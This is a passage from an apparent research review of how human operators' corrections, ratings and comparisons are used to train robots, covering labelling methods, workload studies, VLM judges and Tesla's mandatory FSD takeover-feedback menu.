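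The assumptions fail for tolerated behavior. When the teacher doesn't correct an action, the algorithm applies no loss, so the left side is zero. The assumptions then require the right side to be zero too, which is true only if the robot's action was already the best one. In the example with a cost of 5 and a threshold of 6, the robot's action was not the best one.

Schmittle and colleagues simulated a small car that followed set paths through three homes and chose among 64 short trajectories at each step. Programs acting as teachers named the best trajectory, chose between the robot's trajectory and a random one, or gave rough hints such as "avoid doors". With the teacher that disliked doors, all three kinds of feedback brought the loss close to zero within 5,000 steps, and naming the best trajectory took the fewest corrections. With the other two teachers, learning stalled while the loss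 was still substantial, because the car behaved well enough that they stopped correcting it. When the team varied the threshold for correction, cars trained by the most tolerant teachers followed their path but ignored the stairs and chairs they were supposed to avoid.

Correcting a tolerated action afterwards would supply the missing loss. Schmittle and colleagues did not test this and had no human teachers, so it remains unclear how well people could make such corrections.

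### One label for a whole run

The most common and crudest form of review in recent robot systems is a single label of success or failure for each episode (one complete attempt at the task). *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence uses such labels to train a vision-language-action model to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. In the company's evaluations, raters judge several aspects of each episode's quality, and the team merges these judgments into one label.

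Their method, RECAP, spreads this label over the thousands of steps in an episode. Each step earns a reward of

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{at the last step of a successful episode}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failed episode}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step,}\end{cases}$$

where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. A value function $V$ learns to predict the total reward still to come, which in a successful episode is minus the number of steps left. The advantage of the robot's behavior over the next $N$ steps is the reward it collects plus the change in value:

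$$A=\sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t).$$

Suppose the robot is 60 steps from success. If 10 steps later it is 50 steps away, the advantage is $-10-50+60=0$. If it is still 60 steps away, the advantage is $-10$. The system marks each action as positive or negative depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold, and the policy trains on all the actions and their marks. When the robot works, the system conditions the policy on the positive mark. A label for the whole episode can thus distinguish tolerated stretches, at least by how much time they waste.

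Two tests used no takeovers. In the first, which involved folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 episodes raised the number of successful folds per hour by 50%. In the other, a fold counted as a success only if the shirt's collar faced up, and the shirt started in a position from which the initial policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 episodes, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. An operator might well let a downward-facing collar pass, because nothing breaks and the shirt is folded. Strict labels let the robot learn to avoid this fault. Amin and colleagues consider takeovers poorly suited to such details because taking over disrupts the run, even experts do it with uneven quality, and it can't improve subtle things like overall speed.

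The company's next model uses finer labels. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) had people grade the quality of episodes from 1 to 5 and roughly mark the segments that contained mistakes. During training, the model's prompt includes these labels and the length of the episode. When the robot is in use, the prompt always specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a fast pace. The model can therefore learn from bad episodes without imitating them during use.

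Ai and colleagues tested the labels by training laundry-folding models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their human-operated data and on all of it, once with labels and once without. Performance kept improving as they added worse data with labels, but could decline without them. The labels seem to make mediocre behavior useful, and an archive of tolerated behavior contains a lot of it. But the test removed the human grades and the automatic record of speed together, so it doesn't show how much the human grades contributed.

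### Who earned the success?

A label for a whole episode becomes misleading when an operator has taken over during it. If the robot fumbles a grasp and the operator then completes the task, the bad grasp is labeled as part of a success. If the operator corrects the robot well but the robot later fails on its own, the good correction is labeled as part of a failure.

The error can be large. Suppose the robot ends up with the same bad grasp in 100 episodes. It recovers without help in 20, fails in 40, and in the remaining 40 the operator takes over and completes the task. If these 40 would otherwise have failed, the policy's real chance of success after a bad grasp is 20%, but labels for whole episodes give an estimate of 60% because they count the operator's completions as successes.

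*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a method called HABC. If nobody took over, the whole episode gets the outcome label. Otherwise, only the robot's behavior after the last takeover gets it, because only that part's outcome can be attributed to the current policy. The robot imitates the operator's corrections but does not treat the final outcome as evidence about them.

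The rule removes false credit but also discards information. In the example, dropping the 40 rescued episodes from the estimate for the bad grasp leaves 20 successes out of 60, or 33%, which is still too high. If the operator had rescued every failing episode, the estimate would be 100%. Fang and colleagues let about half of the failing episodes fail without help, which limits the error, but an operator can't do that when a failure would injure someone.

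HABC learns two scores from the labeled behavior. Viability, $p_v$, is the probability that the task will still succeed. Efficiency is the predicted number of steps left, which the system learns only from successful behavior, including the operator's. Let $A_v$ be the change in viability over one step (measured on a log-odds scale), and let $A_e$ be the progress made in that step compared with the expected pace. Actions from the robot's own successful runs then enter training with the weight

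$$g=1+\tanh\big((1-p_v)A_v+p_vA_e\big).$$

If success is unlikely, the weight depends mostly on whether the action improved the odds. An action that raises viability from 20% to 40% without bringing success any closer in time ($A_v\approx 1$, $A_e=-1$) gets a weight of 1.54. If success is already 95% likely, an action that wastes a step without changing the odds gets 0.26. The efficiency score thus separates good from mediocre behavior in runs that went well. Adding it to a version that used only viability shortened successful runs on all three test tasks by 32 to 162 frames.

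The tasks required a two-armed robot to handle soft objects. The team tested each policy 50 times:

| Task | Demonstrations only | HABC, first phase | HABC, best later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a marker in a pouch and zip it | 36% | 60% | 92% |
| Open a paper bag and insert a bottle | 44% | 78% | 88% |
| Put three items in a bag and close it | 12% | 22% | 38% |

The middle column is the fair comparison because HABC and the other methods had the same amount of online training. HABC did best on every task there. The last column reflects more rounds of data and the choice of the best version, which tends to inflate the result. Fang and colleagues never ran HABC without its rule for outcome labels, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the rule and how much from the two scores. The rule also depends on an accurate record of when each takeover began and ended.

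Hi-ORS, the method in *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), takes the opposite approach. It discards every failed episode and imitates everything in the successful ones, including the takeovers. This excludes corrections that didn't work and avoids the need for a learned value function, whose inaccurate estimates Lu and colleagues consider one of two main sources of instability in such training. But the robot also imitates a botched grasp whenever the operator manages to rescue the task. Hi-ORS records the operator's movements at a higher rate than the robot's, which probably reduces the harm by giving the corrections more weight. It learned one real-world task involving contact between objects in 1.5 hours and outperformed both imitation and reinforcement learning methods, so a robot can evidently sometimes learn well even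 when its training data includes mistakes.

In *DexHiL*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep only the part of an episode from the last takeover to task completion. They argue that the robot's actions before a takeover are poor and that episodes with several takeovers contain incoherent movements. After three rounds, their robot hand pulled a tissue from a pack in 19 of 20 trials and lifted a plush toy in 13 of 20. Policies trained on the same number of ordinary demonstrations succeeded in 15 and 7 trials. But the method also gives corrections half of the total training weight, and the tests don't separate the effects of the two changes. Discarding everything before the last takeover also removes tolerated behavior that may have been excellent.

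### When the correction is poor

DexHiL and the first phase of HABC treat the operator's corrections as good. RECAP marks every correction as positive whatever its estimated advantage, and *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adopts this rule for humanoid robots in shops. *ROVE* questions the rule for humanoids with dexterous hands, where the operator controls the whole body through motion capture. Right after taking over, even skilled operators hesitate, pull the hand back or spend time matching their posture to the robot's. On both test tasks, HG-DAgger produced a hesitant policy that did worse than one trained on demonstrations alone.

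*ROVE* therefore divides each takeover into an adaptation stage, in which the operator gets used to the robot's position, and a recovery stage, in which the task advances again. Its rewards resemble RECAP's, with a failure penalty added at the end of the adaptation stage. The behavior that led to a takeover thus counts as a failure, even if the operator then completes the task. In the bad-grasp example, this gives the correct estimate of 20%. But if the operator was impatient and the robot would have recovered in half of the rescued episodes, the real figure is 40% and the estimate is too low.

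The value function is deliberately optimistic. If $\hat V$ is the value that a recorded segment suggests for a situation, the loss is

$$\big|\tau-\mathbf 1\{\hat V<V\}\big|\,(\hat V-V)^2 ,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\hat V<V\}$ is 1 if the segment did worse than predicted and 0 otherwise. With $\tau=0.9$, results above the prediction count nine times as much as results below it. If half of the recoveries from a situation score 0 and half score −100, the learned value is −10 instead of the average of −50. Hesitant corrections then fall short of what the system believes possible, and the policy learns to avoid them.

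Over three rounds, success at erasing a whiteboard rose from 45% to 80%, and success at putting bread in a toaster rose from 56.7% to 86.7%. Where the penalty is placed may also matter. In a variant with a longer prediction horizon, success fell from 65% to 50% when the penalty was moved from the end of the adaptation stage to the start of the takeover, but this difference is only three trials out of 20 and could be chance.

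The five methods treat a rescued episode very differently:

| Method | Robot before the takeover | Operator's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ORS | Imitated if the episode succeeds | Imitated if the episode succeeds |
| DexHiL | Discarded | Kept if it was the last one |
| RECAP | Scored by the value function | Always positive |
| HABC | No outcome label | Imitated, later with a weight |
| *ROVE* | Scored, with the takeover as a failure | Scored by the value function |

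Knowing whether the robot would have recovered without help would settle the matter, but none of them has the operator judge this. A reviewer could do so for each takeover in a few seconds, though the answer would be a guess.

### What a replay leaves out

Knowing how a run ended can distort a reviewer's judgment. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, an effect called hindsight bias. If a robot swings a glass close to the edge of a counter and nothing happens, the reviewer may consider the movement efficient. If the glass breaks, the same movement looks reckless. This bias is a problem when the reviewer judges whether the movement was wise, but not when the label only records the outcome. Stopping the video before the outcome would help, but it would also hide information the reviewer could use. Evidence on how strongly the bias affects people who review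 robots seems to be lacking.

Recordings also lose context. A camera doesn't show how hard the gripper squeezes an apple, and the bruise may appear a day later. Someone standing next to the robot might have heard a motor strain. A reviewer who wasn't the operator can't tell whether the operator approved of a tolerated stretch or didn't notice it, and an operator who reviews the recording at the end of a shift may not remember.

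The amount of video is another problem. To train a robot to assemble boxes, Amin and colleagues collected 960 episodes per round, with a time limit of 10 minutes each, or up to 160 hours of video. A rater who looks only at the finished box needs a few seconds per episode but can't judge how the robot assembled it. Labels also become less informative as the robot improves. A success label provides 1 bit of information when half of the episodes succeed, but only 0.47 bits on average when 90% succeed.

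Most tolerated behavior is probably unremarkable, so it matters which stretches a reviewer watches. If a fault appears in 1% of stretches, a reviewer has to watch about 300 randomly chosen ones for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 20-second stretches, this takes 100 minutes. Starting with moments where the value function drops would be a faster way to find faults that cause delay or failure. It would not find the grocery robot's rough grip, which causes neither, so some of the stretches should still be random.

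### Letting a model do the reviewing

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, could review all the video. *RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 of them on grading final progress from 1 to 5, given a task description and a recording. The benchmark's own 8-billion-parameter model was off by 0.665 grades on average, GPT-5 mini by 0.691 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.902. Always answering 3 would be off by 1.2 on average if all five grades were equally common. Perfect agreement is too much to expect, since the people in the study by Yu and colleagues often disagreed with their own earlier grades.

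The error varied widely between robots and tasks, which the averages don't show. Gemini 3 Pro was off by 0.37 on one set of recordings and by 1.491 on another. The benchmark's own model, the best overall, was off by 1.394 on recordings of a two-armed robot. These models date from 2025 or early 2026, and newer ones may do better. A team would still have to check a model against human labels for its own robot before relying on it.

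If the labels are then used to train a policy, labeling a failure as a success is more dangerous than the reverse, because the robot learns to repeat the failed behavior. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) therefore emphasizes precision, the share of reported successes that are real. Precision depends on the policy as well as on the judge. Suppose a judge correctly recognizes 90% of successes and 90% of failures. If the robot succeeds in 80 of 100 episodes, the judge reports 74 successes, of which 72 are real. If the robot still has more to learn and succeeds in only 20, the judge reports 26 successes, of which 18 are real, so almost a third of the rewarded episodes are failures.

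Checking for success repeatedly during an episode increases the chance of counting a failure as a success. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* uses a reward model called Robometer as its judge and ends the episode as soon as any segment appears successful. If each of 10 segments had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, nearly 10% of failed episodes would count as successes. The system accepts a success only when Robometer assigns it a probability of at least 85%, which should reduce false alarms but miss more real successes.

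*RoboJev* (2026) presents another judge, a publicly released model that labels whole episodes as success or failure, but does not test whether its labels improve a policy. All of these judges assess whether the robot completed the task or how far it got. The tolerated stretches with costs of 1, 3 and 5 may all come from successful episodes, in which case a judge of completion would grade them the same. A judge trained on quality grades like those of Ai and colleagues might distinguish them, if the difference is visible in the video.

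## How much work is it to answer, and how good are the answers?

Each answer takes the operator time and effort, and a tired or hurried operator may answer badly. In a study with 144 online participants, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, found no support for the hypothesis that smaller answers, such as picking one of two clips, are easier to give than larger ones, such as demonstrating the task.

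### Four kinds of feedback side by side

Half of the participants worked on a lunar lander game, in which the craft has to land upright between two flags. The other half worked on one-word captions for photographs. Everyone gave five answers of each of four kinds, and the order varied between people:

- Demonstrating meant landing the craft with four keys, or typing a caption.
- Thumbs up or down meant judging one recorded landing, or one caption.
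- Choosing meant picking the better of two landings or two captions.
- Marking meant selecting the best portion of a landing with a slider, or the parts of the photograph that best justified the caption.

Koppol and colleagues measured mental load in two ways. During each task, participants had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. Working memory is limited, so people absorbed in the main task should react to the circle more slowly. After each kind of feedback, participants also rated their mental effort on a nine-point scale. The table lists the statistically significant differences, and its last row shows the order of preference.

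| Measure | Lunar lander | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to the circle | Slower when demonstrating than with thumbs | Fastest when marking |
| Reported mental effort | Marking highest; choosing above thumbs | Marking highest |
| Time per answer | Marking longest; choosing longer than thumbs or demonstrating | Marking longest |
| Confidence in each answer | Demonstrating and thumbs above choosing and marking | Demonstrating highest, then thumbs, then the other two |
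| Preference, best first | Demonstrating, choosing, thumbs, marking | Thumbs, choosing, demonstrating, marking |

The published test statistics also give the size of these effects. Leaving aside stable differences between people, the kind of feedback accounted for about 29% of the variation in answer times for the lander and 70% for the captions, but only 8% and 22% of the variation in reaction times. Agreement between people's rankings of the four kinds can be measured from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). For confidence, it was 0.23 for the lander and 0.48 for the captions, and for frustration, 0.13 and 0.24. Marking was clearly the least popular kind, but individuals differed a lot.

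The two measures of load gave conflicting results, as people found marking the hardest but reacted to the circle fastest when marking photographs. Koppol and colleagues suggest that the longer answer times gave people more opportunities to respond to the circle. Photographs may also have helped because they don't change while someone looks at the circle, whereas a lander keeps falling. An operator who has to notice trouble may care more about reaction time than about how hard the questions feel.

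These results carry over to robots only in part. People steered the lander with four keys, but many who taught the robot arm of Bıyık and colleagues struggled to steer it. Koppol and colleagues used the simplest version of every format, so they did not test ten-point ratings or rankings of many clips. Five answers of each kind are too few to show how people tire over a shift, and participants did not have to keep a robot safe while answering. The study measured how confident people were in their answers, but not whether the answers were right.

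### Workload in robot studies

Robot studies often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they did. The overall score is often the average of the six answers on a scale from 0 to 100, with the performance answer reversed so that a higher score always means more work. Some researchers change the questions, which makes scores hard to compare. For example, *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), a comparison of hands-on, joystick and gesture-based teaching, uses a scale from 1 to 7 and leaves out time pressure, which would be one of the most relevant questions for an operator in charge of a moving robot.

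*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) used the questionnaire to compare preference queries with demonstrations. Twelve people compared simulated clips of a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. Twelve others had guided a real arm by hand in the team's earlier study, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026). Physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload averaged 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, but this difference was not significant, and without the question on physical demand the scores were 20.1 and 22.7. Comparing clips therefore took less physical effort but perhaps just as much thinking. Because the groups were small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in overall workload is wide, running from 4 points in favor of demonstrations to 18 in favor of comparisons. The demonstrators also worked without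 time pressure, which *Robots That Know What to Ask* gives as a possible reason for their low scores.

In some conditions, a sentence before the comparison questions named the feature that the robot was unsure about, such as its distance from the person. These explanations significantly lowered workload, and the robot also learned the intended reward better. A better method of choosing the questions also improved learning but had no effect on workload. Some people didn't like the explanations because they wanted to balance several features rather than concentrate on one.

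Comparisons become a burden when there are many of them. For *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with paralysis how an assistive robot should behave in a kitchen. The participants watched videos of the robot and gave their preferences in three ways. A questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and free comments took 6 minutes 16 seconds. A full set of comparisons would have required 153 answers, and people had completed about 41 when the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes. At that rate, the full set would have taken nearly two hours. Comparisons scored worse than free comments on every part of the NASA-TLX workload survey, though they also lasted about five times as long. One person gave free comments right after the comparisons and was still tired enough to raise the group's average effort and frustration scores for free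 comments.

Ratings seem to take less work than comparisons. In White and colleagues' study, 20 participants gave about 14.0 good/bad ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, using clips of one to two seconds. For one simulated robot, whose clips often looked very similar, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. Participants found comparisons more demanding and more discouraging, although they liked the two methods equally. The eight people who rated clips in Kharyal and colleagues' study reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. This is equivalent to 17.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, almost the same as the 17.4 reported for comparisons in Merker and colleagues' study. The tasks and the people differed, so the similar scores mainly suggest that either format can be light work in a short session with nothing to supervise.

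### What goes wrong with the answers

Earlier research that Koppol and colleagues cite found that people give too many positive grades, get tired, and change their standards over time.

Overly generous grades need not do harm if the operator raises them all equally. Adding one point to every grade leaves the order unchanged, and the method of Kharyal and colleagues uses only the order. Generosity does harm when grades cluster at the top of the scale, because the robot can't tell apart stretches that share a grade. This problem does not look severe in robot studies. Most of the 90 people who judged button-pressing clips for Yu and colleagues gave a balanced mix of grades. Participants in the study by Georgiou and colleagues gave the robot's failed attempts at the card game an average of only 4.2 out of 10.

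Shifts in raters' standards are better documented. When Yu and colleagues had people judge the same clips twice, the average grade of 74 of the 90 people moved by more than half a point on the 0-to-10 scale, or by the equivalent for good/bad answers. Forty-eight became more generous and 26 became stricter. The sessions lasted only about half an hour, so standards could change much more over a work shift or a month of supervision. One remedy is to show raters some of their earlier decisions. The interface in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* displays four clips that the person has already scored, two with a predicted reward similar to the new clip's and two with similar movements. The person can revise the old scores or skip a clip that is hard to judge. About 300 scores were enough to teach a simulated robot to press a button,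 but no more than four people tried the interface, and looking at reference clips takes extra time.

People also disagree with each other. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the average participant's answers differed significantly from those of 58% of the others with good/bad labels and 84% with the 0-to-10 scale. Part of this disagreement may come from what people are asked. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a later study by some of the same researchers, 36 people watched videos of a robot making tea. Half of them scored the quality of the behavior from 0 to 100, and the other half estimated what percentage of the task was complete. In one video, the robot dropped the cup at the start and carried on without it. At the last step, its quality score averaged 91, close to the 95 for a perfect run, evidently because raters judged only the movement they had just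 seen. The progress estimate was 23. Raters also disagreed more about quality than about progress, with standard deviations of 28.3 and 15.6 points over the whole video.

Asking about progress therefore makes answers more consistent, and in another test it took no more time or effort than asking about quality. But it hides faults. When the robot dropped the cup onto the table instead of setting it down, the final quality score was 63, while the progress estimate was 89, about the same as for the perfect run.

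There is less evidence on fatigue, but it may do more than add random errors. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments that taught people to compare clips either by the reward collected in each or by how far each fell short of the best possible behavior. People could apply either rule in the task where they had learned it, but in a new task they followed only the reward rule. The paper's hypothesis is that learning about two tasks as well as the harder shortfall rule had tired people. If that is right, an overloaded operator may switch to a simpler standard without mentioning it, and the robot would learn the wrong preference from consistent answers.

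An operator under pressure may also press any button just to make the question go away. The Bradley–Terry model can allow for this with a probability $\varepsilon$ that the answer is random:

$$P(i \text{ judged worse than } j)=\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1+e^{-(C_i-C_j)}}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

Without the correction, the model assigns a probability of about 1 in 3,000 to an operator preferring a stretch with cost 9 to one with cost 1. Training then distorts the learned costs to explain a single careless answer. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the value Christiano and colleagues used, the probability is about 1 in 20, and such an answer has little effect on the learned costs. The correction doesn't restore the information lost to random answers. If 30% of answers are random, a question about two stretches whose costs differ by 2 yields 0.22 bits instead of 0.47, so the operator has to answer more than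 twice as many questions. Measurements of how often operators answer at random under time pressure seem to be lacking. A team could estimate the rate by occasionally including a pair with an obvious answer, since about half of random answers to it will be wrong.

### The cost of one shift

Suppose an operator takes over 40 times in an eight-hour shift and spends 5 seconds rating each takeover immediately. Ratings in the study by White and colleagues took a similar 4.3 seconds each, including the time to watch a very short clip. The alternative is 40 comparisons of two 15-second clips, with 5 seconds to answer each. The table also gives the time for two variations and for the pace of Shankar and colleagues' participants.

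| Feedback | Time per answer | Time for 40 answers | Share of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a takeover right away | 5 s | 3 min 20 s | 0.7% |
| Rating a recorded 15-second clip | 20 s | 13 min 20 s | 2.8% |
| Comparing two clips played side by side | 20 s | 13 min 20 s | 2.8% |
| Comparing two clips played in turn | 35 s | 23 min 20 s | 4.9% |
| Comparing at the pace of Shankar and colleagues' participants | 44 s | 29 min 20 s | 6.1% |

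Comparing clips shown one after the other takes seven times as long as rating takeovers, mostly because the operator has to watch the clips. A rating given right after a takeover is quick because the operator needs no replay. Rating takes four times as long if the operator does it at the end of the shift and has to watch 15 seconds of each takeover. Shortening the clips saves the most time. At the pace of White and colleagues' participants, 40 comparisons would take less than five minutes, but a clip of one or two seconds can't show whether a robot packs a bag carefully.

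The totals leave out the time lost to interruptions. If the operator needs another 10 seconds after each rating to get back to watching the robot, the ratings take 10 minutes instead of 3 minutes 20 seconds. If the robot has to stand still during the questions, it also loses working time. The comparisons can wait until the robot has stopped, though someone then has to pay for the extra half hour. Repeating four of the 40 comparisons to check whether the operator still agrees with the earlier answers adds another 2 minutes 20 seconds.

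Operator minutes also don't measure what the robot learns. The ratings cover only behavior that led to a takeover, while the comparisons can cover behavior that the operator tolerated.

### Would fewer grades help?

Participants in the study by Yu and colleagues repeated good/bad answers far more reliably than exact grades from 0 to 10. Offering fewer grades therefore seems sensible, though a coarse scale can look consistent because it hides small differences, including real ones.

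The repeated grades in that study are roughly consistent with a random error in each grade with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Suppose the true quality of the clips is spread evenly over ten points, the error is the same on every scale, and the learner takes the middle of the chosen grade as its estimate. A rough calculation then gives an average squared error of about 1.4 with 11 grades, 1.8 with four and 2.9 with two. This supports a short scale like the four-level one for takeovers, which adds little error compared with 11 grades, but not a plain thumbs up or down, which doubles it.

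A coarser scale also saves hardly any time. Yu and colleagues' participants took an average of 29 minutes 22 seconds to give 200 good/bad answers and 29 minutes 56 seconds to give 200 grades from 0 to 10, a difference of less than a fifth of a second per clip. The two kinds of answer agreed about equally well with three standard measures of how good the robot's actions were.

There is little direct evidence on the best number of grades. White and colleagues found that very short and very long scales do worse, but this result comes from a single rater. In tests with simulated ratings, their method got worse with more grades, while the newer method of Kharyal and colleagues performed about equally well with any number. Some of the harm from long scales may therefore come from the learning method rather than the raters. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people compared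 two clips by using a slider to show how strongly they preferred one. They found this slightly harder than a plain choice, but the robot learned significantly better from it.

What the grades refer to may matter more than how many there are. The tea-making raters used a 0-to-100 scale for both questions but agreed much more closely on progress, where the ends of the scale have a fixed meaning. A team that can't tie its grades to events could start with about seven and repeat some clips to find out which grades the operator can't tell apart. It can merge those grades later, but it can't split ratings it has already collected into finer grades.

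## Can questions during deployment weaken supervision?

An operator who answers a question while the robot is running has less attention left for the robot. The operator may look away at a bad moment, and may then be slower to take over because it takes time to understand the situation after looking up. If every takeover brings a question, taking over also becomes more of a nuisance, so operators may put up with worse behavior. Experiments with drivers and other people who monitor machines give good reason to worry about distraction and delay. There seem to be no direct measurements of whether questions discourage takeovers.

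### Distraction and delay

The risk depends largely on what the operator is doing when the question appears. Right after taking control, the operator is steering the robot out of trouble, and a question distracts from the steering. If the system waits until the operator hands control back, the question takes attention away from watching a robot that has just failed and may still be in the same difficult spot.

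*The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk* (Klauer, Dingus and colleagues, 2006) used about a year of recordings from 100 cars. Glances away from the road totaling more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels 58 meters in two seconds. Reading four options on a screen and tapping one could easily take that long.

An interruption can cause errors even after it ends. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (2014), Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick had 300 people do a computer task with steps in a fixed order. Interruptions of 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people did steps out of order, and interruptions of 4.4 seconds tripled it. The participants weren't supervising anything, but a five-second rating could make an operator forget what the robot was about to do.

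A question is more likely to coincide with new trouble if takeovers cluster in time. In the earlier example of an eight-hour shift with 40 takeovers, each question occupies the operator for a total of 15 seconds. If trouble arises at random, the operator will need to take over again during 2% of the questions, or less than once a shift. If trouble is ten times as likely just after a takeover, because the robot is still in the same awkward place, this will happen during 19% of the questions, or seven to eight times a shift.

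*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 129 studies of how long drivers need to take control from an automated car. Drivers took longer when they were doing a visual task or holding a device, so a handheld tablet is a poor place for questions. They reacted faster when a sound or vibration alerted them. The operator of a half-trained robot often has to notice the problem without such an alert, so distraction may do more harm there than these delays suggest.

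A second task can also stop people from noticing a problem at all. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), participants used a simple flight simulator with an automatic fault detector that sometimes missed faults. When they also had to steer and manage fuel, and the detector's reliability stayed constant, they became poor at catching the missed faults after about 20 minutes, but they caught them very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. However, steering and managing fuel are continuous tasks and much more demanding than giving an occasional rating.

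### Tesla's takeover menu

Tesla has probably run the largest trial of questions after takeovers, on public roads. Its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. The driver therefore does an operator's job but is a paying customer. Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’* reports nearly half a million subscribers.

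Tesla began inviting drivers to comment on takeovers in 2023. Not Tesla App's *FSD Beta v11* describes a small card that prompted the driver to press a button and record a short voice memo about what had happened. If the driver ignored the card, it disappeared after a few seconds. In late April 2026, FSD v14.3.2 began requiring an answer. The prompt had no dismiss button and stayed on screen until the driver chose a reason or recorded a voice note.

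Tesla asks drivers to "Help Tesla improve Self-Driving by selecting an intervention reason" in release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9.8* (2026). Electrek infers that Tesla wanted cleaner training data, because engineers find it hard to diagnose a takeover when the driver gives no reason. A driver who wants a different parking space and one who is avoiding a crash may both just turn the wheel. The notes don't specify whether the answers are used directly in training or only help engineers decide what to fix.

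Tesla redesigned the menu several times:

| Time in 2026 | Reasons on offer | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| Late April | Preference, Comfort, Critical, Other | Covered climate and navigation controls |
| A few days later | "Navigation" replaced "Other" | Still large |
| About May 1 | Preference, Discomfort, Navigation, Critical | Smaller, and left other controls usable |
| June | Navigation, Parking, Critical, Other | Voice notes lasted at least three seconds |
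| From November 21, early copies of v15 | None | No menu |

Drivers soon found that they could avoid the question by pressing the microphone button on the steering wheel twice, which sent an empty voice note and cleared the screen. According to Infobae's *Tesla te obliga a hablar* (2026), Tesla closed this shortcut in June by making drivers wait about three seconds before ending a note. Choosing an option was then faster, but it usually requires looking at the screen, which the double press did not. The change may therefore have improved the data while reducing drivers' attention to the road.

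Many of the answers Tesla did receive were poor. Several drivers told Electrek that they tapped a random option when none fitted. In Teslarati's *Tesla revises new Intervention Reporting system with Full Self-Driving* (2026), a driver describes choosing "Preference" after taking over to back into a parking space to charge the car, although FSD had done nothing wrong. Others were so annoyed that they always chose "Critical", according to Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026). Even a few such drivers can make reports in a rare category unreliable. If 2% of takeovers are truly critical and drivers choose "Critical" out of irritation in 10% of all takeovers, only about 17% of the "Critical" reports are correct.

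The main safety objection concerned timing. Ro (2026), in *Tesla implements an undismissible feedback window when intervening FSD*, pointed out that the window appeared just after the driver had taken over, when a distraction was least welcome. Early versions also covered controls the driver might need. The window did not appear during phone calls, but drivers had no other dependable way to avoid it.

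The answers may still have been useful. Infobae, citing Not a Tesla App, reported that the answers influenced which features Tesla built first. In a June post reproduced in LatestLY's *Tesla Full Self-Driving Update* (2026), Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, named parking at the destination as by far the biggest reason for takeovers. The post doesn't mention the menu as the source. The release notes for v15, printed in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), list parking choices based on the driver's own habits.

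Drivers with early copies of v15 no longer see the menu, and Teslarati could not determine whether Tesla removed it because of complaints or because it no longer needed the answers. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports that Musk planned the wide release for December, so drivers who still have v14 probably still have to answer. This evidence, all from journalists and enthusiastic owners, shows that some people found the question distracting and gave false answers, but not how many did, how long they looked away or whether anyone crashed as a result.

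### When taking over has a price

The argument that questions discourage takeovers starts from an ordinary fact about effort, which is that people do less of something when it becomes more trouble. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, suppose a compulsory question raises $c$, the effort of intervening, from 2 to 2.5. The probability of a takeover then changes as follows:

| How much better the operator's own action would be | Without the question | With the question |
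|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 31% |
| 3 | 84% | 69% |
| 5 | 99.87% | 99.38% |

Operators would mostly stop correcting small faults. They would still correct nearly all grave faults, but the share they let pass would more than quadruple, from one in 740 to one in 160. The increase in $c$ is invented, and the last row depends heavily on the assumption that the normal distribution holds for such rare cases, which nobody has checked.

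The robot would also learn less from the absence of a takeover, which could become misleading. If the question raised the intervention threshold in the five-stretch example from 6 to 7.5, the operator would tolerate the stretch with cost 7, and Expert Intervention Learning would treat it as good enough. In the middle row, takeovers would occur in 69% of cases, and MILE would infer a difference of 2.5 instead of 3 if its engineer left $c$ at 2.

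A little extra effort per takeover might also help by deterring some of the unnecessary corrections that Wang, Wang and colleagues observed, but only if it deterred unnecessary takeovers more than necessary ones.

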